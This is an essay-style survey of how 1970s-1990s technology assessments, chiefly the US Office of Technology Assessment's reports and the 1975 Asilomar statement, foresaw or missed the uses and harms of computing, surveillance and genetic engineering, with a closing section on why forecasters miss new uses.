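Robert Lucky, an engineer who spent much of his career at Bell Labs, later wrote about why the telecommunications industry had failed to foresee the web. He pointed to services whose value depends on how many other people use them. Among n users there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so growing from 100 users to 1,000 raises the number of possible conversations between two people from 4,950 to 499,500, about a hundredfold.

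The usual ways of measuring demand work poorly for services that connect people. A company that tests a film library in 200 homes learns something about demand in two million, because the films are the same, but it would learn very little from testing a chat service in those 200 homes, because almost nobody its customers want to talk to would be there. Small trials therefore tend to favour services in which a company supplies the content, even if people would prefer to talk to each other. One of Elton's requirements for a useful trial was a large enough number of possible connections, and he found that organisers had often ignored such requirements.

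Mail came to dominate the ARPANET when the network had only a few dozen computers, so the number of users is not the whole explanation. Mail succeeded there because the users already had reasons to write to each other. Elton described a mid-1970s trial of two-way cable television for elderly people in Reading, Pennsylvania, probably the most successful of the trials that the National Science Foundation paid for. The foundation's other projects mostly connected people to experts or to television programmes made elsewhere. The organisers in Reading relied mainly on what the town's residents could offer one another, and the service continued long after the grant ran out.

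## Computers, privacy and surveillance

Companies planning home information services had to guess what households would enjoy and pay for. Assessors who worried about computers and privacy had an easier task in one respect, because the police forces, employers and mailing-list firms that concerned them already collected information by hand and would clearly want more of it. This should make harms easier to foresee than uses, but American assessments from 1973 to 1987 only partly support that expectation. Most of the harms they described came about, but they mentioned some of the largest harms of computing only in passing or not at all.

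### Capability, motive and rule

The assessors usually identified something that computers made possible, named someone with a reason to do it, and checked which rule or practical obstacle would stop that person.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computer-Based National Information Systems* (1981), a survey for Congress of the country's large computer systems, anticipated a legal problem with electronic mail. American investigators could ask postal officials to note the outside of a suspect's envelopes, a practice called a mail cover, without a search warrant, but they needed a warrant to read the letters. Because an electronic message may have no separate outside and inside, OTA expected that it could become hard to tell a mail cover from a wiretap unless some form of coding sealed the message. This argument didn't depend on how many people would use electronic mail or when, which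 OTA got wrong in its postal study a year later.

Anyone could look up American property transfers, licences, births and deaths, but the work of searching paper files gave people some privacy. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) argued that computerised files would remove this protection and that a market for the information would increase interest in it. Websites now sell such records to anyone who types in a name.

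*Federal Government Information Technology* (1985), an OTA report on electronic surveillance, identified five places where someone could get at an electronic mail message: the sender's terminal or files, the line, the recipient's mailbox, a printed copy, and the mail company's administrative files. Existing law gave little or no protection at most of these points. The main law on eavesdropping dated from 1968, when the usual tools were telephone taps and hidden microphones.

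OTA also asked federal agencies about their current and planned surveillance, and 142 of their divisions replied. Only one monitored or intercepted electronic mail, but five more planned to. The agencies reported 85 computer systems for law enforcement, investigation or intelligence, holding about 288 million records on 114 million people. None of the systems' operators supplied the figures OTA wanted on how accurate the records were.

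Asking people what they intend to do with a technology probably predicts its use better than asking experts what others will do, but it works only if those people are free to answer. OTA left the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) out of its survey because its report was unclassified. The NSA later ran one of the most notorious surveillance programmes of the following decades, the bulk collection of records of Americans' telephone calls, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed in 2013.

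### A payment network designed for spying

In October 1971 a group of academics and technologists at Georgetown University in Washington took the opposite approach, starting with a motive for surveillance and then looking for the means. Gizmodo's *1970s Researchers Predicted Debit Cards Would Be Great For Surveillance* quotes their task, which was to advise the head of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, on a system for watching everybody in the Soviet Union without being too obvious about it.

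The group designed an electronic payment network rather than a system of cameras or microphones. In such a network, a shop's terminal reads the customer's card, checks with the bank and moves the money. It would also have supplied the statistics for a planned economy. Paul Armer, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, wrote in 1975 that, among unobtrusive systems, it was "the best surveillance system we could imagine".

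Armer then said that the danger of an American version would depend on the share of transactions it recorded, how far it centralised the data, and how fast the information moved. If every purchase over $10 had to go through the network immediately, the network would show where a person was each time they made one. But he also said, in a passage reprinted in *Surveillance capitalism and cashless society* (2024), that he could not define the system in detail because nobody had built it, and that its final form would emerge from intensive competition.

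Two of Armer's three conditions now hold. Americans make most of their payments electronically, and approval takes seconds. The third does not, because the data is spread over thousands of banks, several card networks and the shops themselves rather than held centrally. Governments have obtained some of it anyway. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury got records from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, as newspapers revealed in 2006.

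The exercise was a hazard review, so it could not show that a secret police force would get hold of such a network. It also covered only one user of the information, the secret police, but much of the interest in purchase records has come from banks looking for fraud and companies looking for buyers.

### Warnings about record keepers

In 1972 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) set up a committee under the RAND engineer Willis Ware to study the harm that computer files on people might do. Ware (1973) traced the opportunities for misuse to the concentration of information in one place and people's ability to reach it from terminals elsewhere. The foreword to the committee's report, HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, also warns that some uses of computers for record keeping might turn out to be "oversimplified solutions to complex problems", with some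 of the most disadvantaged citizens as their victims.

Something similar happened in Australia between 2015 and 2019, when the government compared welfare records with tax records to find people it had overpaid. Its program, known as Robodebt, spread a person's yearly earnings evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits in the other half therefore appeared to have hidden income. The government sent unlawful demands for repayment to hundreds of thousands of people before it abandoned the program and refunded the money.

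*Federal Government Information Technology* (1986), OTA's volume on government record systems, singled out three practices: computer matching of this kind, linking separate record systems by network, and drawing up computer profiles of types of people. By 1986 the report was describing these practices as much as forecasting them. In the 1960s the public argument had been about a proposed national statistical centre, which the government never built. With networks and matching, agencies could combine their records without one.

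OTA made its broadest forecast in 1981, when it described a trend towards a "glass house society". Computers would store a person's finances, medical and educational histories, shopping habits, daily movements and communications, and the owners of the data might sell it and use it in ways the person could not control. Nearly all of this has happened. In 2011, for example, the FBI obtained 127 days of location records for a robbery suspect's mobile phone without a warrant, and in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that it should have had one.

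OTA was also right about political mailing lists. It noted that campaigners were buying and swapping details of people's religion, income, donations and past support for causes, and that such a list resembles a political dossier. In 2018 Facebook admitted that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that wanted the data for political campaigns, might have improperly obtained data on up to 87 million users.

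OTA also warned about statistical models that predict who will commit a crime. It expected particularly difficult questions if the results discriminated against groups that had suffered discrimination before. American courts now use such risk scores, and statisticians have argued since 2016 about whether they are unfair to Black defendants.

OTA's poorer forecasts mostly concerned gadgets. Pocket-sized "lie detectors" that measured stress in the voice were already on sale in 1981, and OTA expected wristwatch-sized ones within a few years. It noted that nobody had shown they were reliable, and they never became common. It also wrote that cheap automated surveillance would follow if computers learned to recognise voices and pictures within the next decade, as some experts expected, but cheap face recognition took about three decades.

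The 1981 study was strongest on system failures. It described a recent failure of the ARPANET, in which bad data from one machine spread through the software that directed traffic and stopped the network, even though the designers had written that software to contain failures. Software meant to protect a system also caused the failure of July 2024, when a faulty update to a CrowdStrike security program crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks.

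OTA also warned that an error in an automated market could ruin a brokerage house within minutes, before anyone noticed it. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American broker Knight Capital about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. The firm survived only because investors rescued it in exchange for most of its shares.

In *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), OTA estimated that employers evaluated about 6 million American office workers partly or entirely on computer statistics. Most of these workers did clerical or other repetitive work. OTA thought monitoring would probably reach a large number of workers "at all organizational levels" eventually. It gave no date, but it was right that monitoring would spread. Employers now time warehouse staff and delivery drivers by the minute, and during the pandemic many put monitoring software on the laptops of salaried staff working from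 home.

Employers' enthusiasm for the results is less clear. *Computers Snoop on Workers*, in The Moscow Times, reports on an International Labour Organization survey of 393 firms in Canada, Europe and the United States, two-thirds of which thought electronic monitoring was ineffective or even counterproductive.

OTA's *Intellectual Property Rights in an Age of Electronics and Information* (1986) raised the concern that people could copy electronic works cheaply and in private, where copyright owners would struggle to catch them. Many households already taped records, so OTA could extrapolate from an existing habit. The file-sharing service Napster opened in 1999, and American revenue from recorded music roughly halved over the next 15 years.

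These successes deserve somewhat less credit because an educated member of the public in 1981 could have predicted more surveillance without an assessor's help. OTA itself cited polls that showed steadily rising concern about privacy, directed equally at government and private data systems. The specific predictions deserve more credit, such as the prediction that electronic mail would lack the equivalent of a sealed envelope.

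The documents were not independent of one another either. Ware also sat on OTA's advisory panels in 1981 and 1987, and the privacy scholar Alan Westin sat on the 1981 and 1985 panels.

### The harms they barely mentioned

OTA's 1981 study had the widest scope of these documents, so it is the fairest one to check for mentions of the harms that came later. The table lists four of those harms, each with the closest passage from the study's discussion of privacy, security and crime.

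| Harm | Nearest passage in 1981 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | "Blackmail" and "extortion", as two items in a list of threats | Criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. In 2021 one attack shut the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast for several days |
| Spam | Mailing lists on paper | Unwanted messages made up most of the world's email for much of the 2000s |
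| Identity theft | "Unauthorized disclosure" and alteration of credit files, in the same list | About 24 million American victims in 2021, by the Justice Department's estimate |
| Advertising-funded tracking | Shops that sell purchase records, and systems that log what people receive at home | Websites and apps record what people read and search for, and sell advertisers access to them |

The prediction about tracking came closest to being right. OTA wrote that automated information systems could record and analyse what flowed into homes in far more detail than bookshops and newspapers could, and it feared that this would discourage free speech. It had no reason to expect that advertisers would pay for most of the services and that users would be tracked in exchange.

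Spam was easier to foresee. In May 1978 a marketer at the computer maker DEC sent an advertisement to several hundred ARPANET users, many of whom complained. Baran chaired one of the study's advisory panels. But OTA's discussion of unsolicited mail relied on a federal privacy commission, which had regarded such mail as socially benign and was not very concerned about the mailing lists used to send it. That view was reasonable while the cost of paper and postage kept the volume tolerable, but electronic mail removed that cost.

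Ransomware requires a victim who depends on a computer, strong encryption that a criminal can use, and a way to collect the money without being caught. OTA understood the dependence on computers very well, but it discussed encryption only as a means of protection. An early form of ransomware arrived on floppy disks in 1989 and told victims to mail payment to a post office box in Panama, and police soon arrested the sender. Ransomware became much more profitable after cryptocurrencies appeared. An assessor who examines one capability at a time will tend to miss harms that depend on a combination of them.

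OTA's account of who harms whom also left out identity theft and spam. OTA noted that studies of computer crime had dealt with people who attacked organisations, and that some observers wanted to add organisations that cheated their customers. Neither category includes a stranger who defrauds thousands of ordinary people. The lists of home services had a similar gap.

A rough count suggests that technology assessments did not predict the harms of computing much better than its uses. If the ten main harms are government surveillance, trade in personal data, monitoring at work, unjust automated decisions, large breakdowns, illegal copying, ransomware, spam, identity theft and harassment by other users, the assessments clearly predicted the first six. That recall of 60 percent is about the same as for Baran's 1970 list of services. The comparison favors the assessments of harm, since it compares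 several documents with Baran's single list, and anyone who has read the documents will find it hard to choose the ten harms impartially.

Precision looks high, but most of the warnings say that something "may" or "could" happen, which Mullins would not count as a forecast.

### Whether the warnings changed anything

The 1973 report had the clearest effect on the law. Ware's committee proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice. Its main rules were that nobody should keep a secret system of records on people, and that people should be able to see and correct their own records. An organisation that collected information for one purpose should not use it for another without consent. The IT Law Wiki describes these principles as the basis of the Privacy Act of 1974 and of the privacy guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Watergate scandal helped the Act pass, since it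 had just shown Congress what officials might do with information about their opponents.

The Act had a modest effect on record keeping. It applied to federal agencies but not companies. It required agencies to collect only "relevant" data, but OTA reported in 1981 that collection had dipped slightly once and was growing again. Agencies could share data for any "compatible" purpose, and they interpreted that word in various ways. They were also reluctant to discard old records, and cheaper computer memory was removing what incentive they had to do so.

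OTA's 1985 report also preceded a law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, but wasn't solely responsible for it. Members of Congress had introduced the bills in September 1985, a month before OTA published the report. OTA had suggested that Congress might protect electronic mail equally at all five points. The Act extended protection to electronic mail, but not equally. Investigators could obtain messages more than 180 days old from a mail company without a warrant.

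No comparable federal law followed the 1987 report on monitoring at work. OTA had found that American law did not require monitoring to be fair, and that unions represented less than a fifth of office workers. It saw reason to believe that monitoring caused stress, but the research could not separate monitoring's effect from that of badly designed jobs and equipment. For example, the computer that timed directory assistance operators' calls also sent them the next call as soon as the line was free. The UC Berkeley Labor Center's *35 Years Under Electronic Monitoring and Still Waiting for Worker Rights* reports that OTA recommended a "wait and see" approach because it lacked data, and that decades of later research have found that monitoring increases stress and causes other harms.

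At a U.S. Senate hearing on the Privacy for Consumers and Workers Act, Senator Paul Simon cited the 1987 report and stressed that his bill would not prohibit monitoring, but only require employers to give notice of it. Congress never passed the bill, although a few states, including Connecticut and New York, later adopted notice laws. Unlike the Privacy Act, which came just after a scandal and restrained agencies that Congress already funded and supervised, Simon's bill would have applied to private employers, most of whose office staff had no union to argue for it.

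## Genetic engineering

Hazard reviews and use forecasts can be compared more cleanly for genetic engineering than for computing, because different people produced them at different times. Scientists reviewed the hazards in 1975, before anyone had a product to sell, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) forecast the uses in 1981 and 1984.

Recombinant DNA technology joins DNA from different organisms. A researcher cuts out a gene with enzymes, inserts it into a small ring of DNA called a plasmid, and puts the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene whenever it divides and may also make the protein the gene codes for. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen developed the method in California in the early 1970s.

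### Matching hazard with containment

Researchers usually used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. People worried that it might pick up a dangerous gene in the laboratory and become able to transmit cancer, as The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes. In 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg called for a pause in some of the experiments, and researchers widely observed it. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* recounts how scientists, policymakers and journalists met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide how the work could resume.

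*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out the method the conference adopted, in which researchers should estimate the risk of each type of experiment and match the level of containment to it.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
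| Low | Copying DNA from cold-blooded animals in bacteria | Restricted access, safety cabinets, no pipetting by mouth |
| Moderate | Copying random pieces of mammal or bird DNA in bacteria | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Giving the most virulent human pathogens resistance to more drugs | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or burned exhaust air, weakened bacteria |

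The weakened bacteria could hardly multiply outside a laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected them to make the work safer by "many orders of magnitude". They also wanted scientists to put off some experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

This method needs only a ranking of experiments by risk, which is much easier to produce than probabilities. Mammal DNA, for example, was ranked as riskier than frog DNA because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew whether bacteria carrying such DNA could infect higher organisms, and they expected to revise the risk classes up or down. They thought many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

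### How the rules were relaxed

The Asilomar recommendations became the model for the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. NIH issued the first version in 1976 and began to relax it in 1978. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment.

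Several findings supported the change. In 1977 biologists discovered that animal genes contain long stretches that a cell has to cut out before it can use the genes. Bacteria can't do this, so they would rarely make a working protein from a random piece of animal DNA. Researchers also exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. The DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself.

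NIH made exceptions to its rules before it had finished relaxing them. In 1979 it allowed the biotechnology company Genentech to make human growth hormone on a larger scale. It also let Genentech work with the US Department of Agriculture on copying parts of the foot-and-mouth virus, the first exception to the ban on copying DNA from a virulent pathogen.

No known epidemic has come from this kind of laboratory work. But when people act on a warning, the absence of harm alone doesn't show whether the fear was mistaken or the precautions worked. It is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If n experiments pass without an accident, the highest risk per experiment, p, that is still reasonably compatible with that record is given by (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n. Ten thousand safe experiments therefore can't rule out a risk of about 1 in 3,300, which would be far too high for an organism that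 could start an epidemic.

The period after the rules were relaxed provides better evidence. No trouble followed when most laboratories stopped using containment and companies began growing engineered bacteria in tanks of thousands of litres, which suggests that containment had not been holding back a real danger. Laboratories also make mistakes, as the escapes of the SARS virus in 2003 and 2004 showed, so engineered bacteria have probably escaped many times without doing noticeable harm. This is a good reason to think that the fear was exaggerated for ordinary experiments, but not for work on the most dangerous pathogens, where strict containment remained in place.

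The Asilomar statement dealt with accidents and did not mention weapons. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that posed as a civilian organisation. According to scientists who later left it, its laboratories engineered disease-causing bacteria to resist antibiotics. The statement had put such experiments in its upper risk classes, but on the assumption that researchers would want to prevent harm.

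By 1986 the American debate had moved on to the deliberate release of engineered organisms. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy considered whether products of the new methods posed greater risks than those of traditional breeding, and treated the new methods as an extension of the older ones. It was particularly concerned about engineered microbes in the environment because some might reproduce and spread.

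### The 1981 timetable

OTA's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) grew out of a 1976 request by 30 members of the House. It included a timetable by Genex, a young biotechnology company, for over 100 compounds that engineered microbes might make. Eight Genex scientists judged which compounds microbes could produce and when the technology would work in the laboratory, then compared the likely cost of production with the selling price. For example, a compound could be ready for manufacture within five years if the laboratory work would take only two and the compound sold for at least $1.32 a pound. For manufacture within twenty years, the minimum price was 48 cents a pound, or 28 cents for the largest-volume chemicals.

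The method considers cost as well as feasibility, which AT&T did badly when planning the Picturephone. But Genex had an interest in the outcome, since it sold this kind of research to large companies. Its timetable also left out the time needed to build factories and get regulatory approval, so the dates below are slightly unfair to Genex, though not enough to matter for the late ones.

| Product | Technology ready by | First American approval |
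|---|---|---|
| Human insulin | 1986 | 1982 |
| Human growth hormone | 1986 | 1985 |
| Interferon | 1986 | 1986 |
| Hepatitis vaccine | 1986 | 1986, for hepatitis B |
| Growth hormone for cattle | 1986 | 1993 |
| Gene treatment for sickle-cell disease | 1996 | 2023 |
| Gene treatment for thalassaemia | 2001 | 2022 |
| Gene treatment for haemophilia | 2001 | 2022 |

### Medicines

The early successes were the easiest to forecast. By 1981 researchers had engineered bacteria to make human insulin, growth hormone and interferon. The uses of the first two were also known, because doctors had been treating patients for years with insulin from animals and growth hormone from human corpses.

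OTA was less sure how much difference engineered versions of existing drugs would make. Its chapter *The Pharmaceutical Industry* reported no real shortage of animal insulin and doubted that many patients would be better off with human insulin. The agency that collected growth hormone from about 60,000 pituitary glands a year also thought it could meet current demand. In 1985, however, the United States stopped distributing that hormone after several recipients died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The engineered version then became necessary. HIV created the same need for engineered clotting proteins, because the ones haemophiliacs used came from donated blood. OTA had warned that those proteins carried hepatitis and that engineered ones would not, but doctors first reported AIDS a few months after the study appeared.

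The forecasts for vaccines were less accurate. The timetable listed vaccines against seven human viruses or groups of viruses: hepatitis, influenza, herpes, chickenpox, rubella, Epstein-Barr and one it associated with the common cold. Only the hepatitis vaccine arrived on time. Engineered vaccines against influenza and shingles, which the chickenpox virus causes, followed in 2013 and 2017. Precision is therefore one in seven, or three in seven if dates are ignored. OTA was most confident about a foot-and-mouth vaccine for livestock, which it thought would probably be on sale outside the United States by 1985, but farmers still mostly use vaccines made from killed virus.

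The timetable also did not include the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer. American regulators approved the vaccine in 2006. Assessors in 1981 could hardly have listed it, because the evidence linking the virus to the cancer came a few years later.

OTA expected monoclonal antibodies, which bind to a single target, to be most useful at first in diagnostic tests. It also suggested using them to stop patients rejecting transplanted kidneys, and the first monoclonal antibody treatment, approved in 1986, was for this purpose. But it mainly thought of medicines as ways to supply proteins that the body lacks or could use more of. Many of the best-selling antibodies instead block one of the body's own proteins. Adalimumab, for example, treats arthritis by blocking a protein that causes inflammation.

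OTA was right that hormones might be used to treat obesity, but it greatly underestimated the market. It named two hormones that signal fullness to the brain as possible obesity drugs and put the market for such drugs at about $85 million a year. Wegovy, which imitates a different gut hormone and is made using engineered yeast, had sales of more than $8 billion in 2024. That is about a hundred times as much, or roughly 25 times after inflation. The $85 million estimate reflected what people were paying for drugs that worked poorly, just as the number of mobile phones in 1980 reflected a shortage of radio channels.

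Forecasters of medical technology have rarely checked whether their predictions were accurate. Doos, Packer and Stevens (2016), in *Past speculations of the future*, found 15 studies that forecast health technologies 3 to 20 years ahead. Thirteen relied on experts, alone or with other methods. Doos and colleagues left the accuracy of the forecasts for further research.

### New uses for approved medicines

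A medicine's main use may still be unknown when it is approved. OTA listed viral infections and several cancers as uses for interferon. In 1993 doctors also began using one form of it to treat multiple sclerosis, which OTA had not listed.

In *Measuring Exaptation and Its Impact on Innovation, Search, and Problem Solving* (2017), Pierpaolo Andriani, Ayfer Ali and Mariano Mastrogiorgio studied how common exaptation is among medicines. Exaptation is a term from biology for a feature that takes on a function it did not evolve for. They collected new uses for medicines already on the American market and measured how far each was from the original use in a classification of diseases. About 42 percent of the new uses were outside the medicine's intended field.

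This is one of the few numerical estimates of how often a technology is put to uses its makers did not plan. The 42 percent is a share of the new uses, not of all uses of medicines. Distance between diseases is an imperfect measure of surprise. A drug that calms the immune system may treat the joints, the gut and the skin, which are far apart in a medical classification, yet a specialist could have predicted all three uses. Companies may also know of several possible uses and seek approval for the easiest one first. The figure includes only uses that somebody tried and recorded.

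### Chemicals and food

The timetable's largest failure was in chemicals. Genex concluded that within 20 years engineered microbes could make all the compounds on its list more cheaply than conventional methods. About 70 percent of the list's $27 billion market value was in groups dominated by bulk chemicals such as methane, ammonia and ethylene glycol (the main ingredient of antifreeze). Almost all of these chemicals still come from oil, gas or coal. The good record in medicines therefore has little effect on the timetable's accuracy when the forecasts are weighted by market value.

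OTA's chapter *The Chemical Industry* assumed that oil would become scarcer and more expensive, but the price of oil roughly halved in 1986. OTA clearly identified the other obstacles: sugar prices were rising along with oil prices, wood and straw were hard to break down, and extracting a product from a dilute broth took a lot of energy.

Even without the fall in the oil price, the timetable for ethylene glycol conflicted with Genex's own pricing rule. Ethylene glycol sold for 31 cents a pound in 1980, less than a quarter of the price the rule required for production within five years. The rule placed it in the twenty-year group, but the timetable gave it five years. The five-year figure probably covered only the technical work, which a reader looking for a commercial forecast could easily have missed.

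OTA also compared Genex's list of organic chemicals with one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the two lists agreed on only about 20 percent of the products. OTA took this as a sign of how uncertain such long-range predictions are, but still estimated in its *Summary* that the economic impact would be "in the billions of dollars per year for dozens of chemicals within 20 years".

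Ethanol is a partial exception, since American distilleries ferment huge quantities of it from maize, mostly because the government supports ethanol as a fuel. For decades they used ordinary yeast. OTA had suggested a microbe that makes its own enzymes for breaking down starch, and distilleries began using engineered yeast of this kind in about 2012.

In food, OTA correctly expected isolated successes but no industry-wide effect in the near future. One success was rennin, the enzyme that curdles milk for cheese. Genex expected the technology to be ready by 1986, American regulators accepted the engineered version in 1990, and most American cheesemakers now use it. In December 1981, UNIDO, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, published a digest of OTA's study that gave a good deal of space to protein from microbes. Imperial Chemical Industries had already engineered a bacterium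 to grow better on methanol to make such protein, but later gave up the product because soya was cheaper.

OTA called the use of engineered microbes in mines, oil wells and pollution control "somewhat speculative". They have found almost no commercial use there.

### Crops and livestock

OTA expected applications in plants and animals to take longer than those in microbes, and they did. The first engineered food crop, a slow-softening tomato, went on sale in the United States in 1994. Soybeans that survive weedkiller, and maize and cotton that resist insects, followed in 1996. Engineered varieties now cover more than 90 percent of the American land planted with each of these three crops.

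In 1981, the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) came close to predicting insect-resistant crops. It noted that some bacteria make toxins that kill insects, and expected genetic engineering to produce more potent bacteria for farmers to spray. Companies instead put the toxin gene into the plants themselves, which OTA did not foresee because nobody had yet moved a foreign gene into a plant.

The most famous promise for crops has not been fulfilled so far. UNIDO later recalled that enthusiasts in the late 1970s had expected to engineer crops that take their own nitrogen from the air, which would save fertiliser. It suggested that many scientists had made such promises so fervently because they wanted a nervous public to accept the technique. If so, the debate about hazards helped to inflate the forecasts of benefits.

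By the early 1990s, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was telling Congress that many new farm technologies would be available within the decade. The forecast was right about crops, but it covered only a few years, and companies were already running field trials.

Livestock changed less. Growth hormone for dairy cows reached American farms in 1994, but only a minority of farmers adopted it, and the European Union banned it. American regulators first approved an engineered animal as food, a fast-growing salmon, in 2015. OTA had devoted an appendix to breeding methods such as artificial insemination and embryo transfer, which did far more for ordinary farmers than engineered animals did. Artificial insemination was already used for 60 percent of American dairy cattle in 1981, so OTA was mostly describing an existing practice.

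### The 1984 study

OTA's *Commercial Biotechnology* (1984) was more about international competition than particular products. OTA expected the new methods to be used for medicines, farming, speciality chemicals and food additives, environmental work, bulk chemicals and energy, and "bioelectronics", which combines biological molecules with electronic devices.

On a strict reading, the forecast came true for the first three of these six sectors, but barely for environmental uses and bulk chemicals. Bioelectronics produced one major success, the enzyme-based glucose sensors that diabetics use, but not computers built from proteins. The forecast gave no dates or amounts for these sectors, so a few products in each would have made it true. OTA also expected Japan to become the most serious rival to the United States. American companies kept their lead, and the strongest competition in medicines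 came from Europe.

### Identifying people

One of the companies OTA mentioned in 1981 was Cetus, a California company that had applied for a patent on making ethylene glycol biologically. The process never became important. In 1983 Kary Mullis, a chemist at Cetus, thought of a way to copy a chosen piece of DNA millions of times in a test tube. This method, the polymerase chain reaction, later let police identify people from tiny traces of blood or saliva.

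The first forensic DNA tests grew out of research on how genes vary. In 1984 the British geneticist Alec Jeffreys noticed genetic patterns that differed from one person to the next. Police in Leicestershire used his test in 1986 while investigating two murders. It cleared a young man who had confessed to one of them and later helped convict the killer.

OTA assessed forensic DNA testing in *Genetic Witness* (1990). By then, courts in most American states had admitted DNA evidence, and it was largely clear what people would use the tests for. OTA found the tests reliable if skilled people carried them out properly, and discussed laboratory standards and police databases.

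*Impacts of Applied Genetics* could hardly have included the use of DNA to identify suspects, because its subject was microbes, plants and animals. Its forecasts also started from products that a factory could make, and identifying a suspect is not one. An assessor who had started with police work would have had a better chance of anticipating this use, because detectives already used fingerprints and blood groups, and geneticists knew by 1980 that some stretches of DNA vary greatly between people.

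Police use of family-history databases was harder to foresee. In April 2018 Californian police arrested Joseph DeAngelo for a series of murders and rapes in the 1970s and 1980s. Investigators had uploaded a DNA profile from a crime scene to GEDmatch, a website where amateur genealogists looked for relatives. They found distant cousins of the suspect and traced the family trees to him. American police have since used the method in hundreds of cases.

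Police searches of genealogy databases depended on cheap home DNA tests, the hobby of genealogy, and a website that let anyone upload a profile, none of which the police had built. A person can be traced through a cousin's DNA profile without knowing it, so the usual safeguard of asking people to consent to the use of their own data doesn't work well. In 2019 GEDmatch began requiring users to opt in before the police could search their profiles, but this protects only the users themselves.

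### Embryo editing

People had warned about embryo editing for decades. OTA's 1984 paper *Human Gene Therapy* distinguished between changing cells in a patient's body, which affects only that patient, and changing an embryo, sperm or egg, which can affect descendants. The NIH committee that reviewed gene therapy experiments announced in the mid-1980s that it would not consider proposals for heritable changes. A 1997 European convention prohibited such changes in the countries that ratified it.

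These warnings were not forecasts, since nobody said when or where the first edited child would be born. They became more urgent after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise way to cut DNA at a chosen place. In 2015, Chinese scientists reported editing human embryos that could not develop into babies. That December, an international summit in Washington declared it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society.

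In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Earlier debates had usually concerned couples who would otherwise pass on a serious inherited disease. He had instead tried to disable a gene in healthy embryos so that the children would resist HIV, which their father carried. Doctors could already reliably prevent infection from the father at conception. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019.

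The earlier assessors had foreseen the act and the objections to it, but not its purpose. Their rules seemed to hold for about thirty years, but for most of that time nobody had a practical tool for breaking them, and somebody broke them within six years of CRISPR becoming available.

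## Why some uses are foreseen and others missed

The economist Joseph Schumpeter treated the first successful sale of an invention as the end of the uncertainty about it, after which other firms merely imitate. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), Nathan Rosenberg argued that much of the uncertainty begins at that point, because the improvements and most of the uses are still to come. He preferred the word "ignorance" to "uncertainty" for the laser and the computer, because nobody had even a rough idea of the odds.

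Rosenberg called his evidence "anecdotal", and he looked only at technologies that became economically important, so their early observers were almost bound to look too cautious. A sample that included the Picturephone and antifreeze from microbes would also have shown forecasts that were too optimistic. But his explanations fit the telephone, the post and the internet well. Each factor he identified tends to cause errors in some kinds of forecast (of use, timing or scale) but not others.

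### Old descriptions of new things

People tend to describe a new technology as a better version of something they already have. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), for example, based its list of uses for electronic mail on the contents of letterboxes. Rosenberg found the same habit in the 1830s and 1840s, when people thought of railways as feeders for canals. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to link two points that a wire couldn't connect, such as a ship and the shore. A future leader of the broadcasting industry could think of only one regular use for public broadcasting, the Sunday sermon, because he knew of no other occasion when one person regularly addressed a mass public.

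Treating a new technology as a replacement for an old one mainly leads forecasters to miss uses the old one never had. It also leads them to underestimate scale when they take the old market as the limit. It does little harm to the forecast that the old job will move to the new technology, as when radio linked ships to the shore and bills moved to screens. Most of the uses on a list made this way therefore tend to occur, but the list leaves out many others.

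Uses can be harder to foresee when there is no old technology to start from. The laser didn't obviously replace anything, and Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first refused to apply for a patent on it because light waves had never mattered to communications.

### Uses that users find

The French telephone administration planned the Minitel for looking up information, but people began using it to chat with strangers. Rosenberg gives the older example of the steam engine. British inventors developed it to pump water out of mines, and people long regarded it only as a pump. Medicine has many such cases. Doctors first used beta blockers for two heart conditions, but by the 1990s they were prescribing them for more than 20 conditions, including alcoholism.

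In *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), the MIT economist Eric von Hippel traced who had developed important innovations in several industries. Users had developed most of those in scientific instruments, while manufacturers had developed most of those in engineering plastics. A forecaster who talks only to manufacturers will therefore miss much more in some fields than in others. Von Hippel recommended studying "lead users", who have a need well before the rest of the market and gain a lot from meeting it. Consultants had proposed a similar "leading edge" method to the Canadian government in 1979. It would probably not have helped with text messaging, because the industry's most advanced customers were travelling businessmen and the enthusiasts turned out to be teenagers.

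Unplanned uses lower a forecast's recall and undermine any forecast of consequences that depends on those uses, but forecasts of the number of users often remain accurate. Vinton Cerf's forecast of how many people would be on the internet in 2000 was close, and he didn't need to know what they would use it for.

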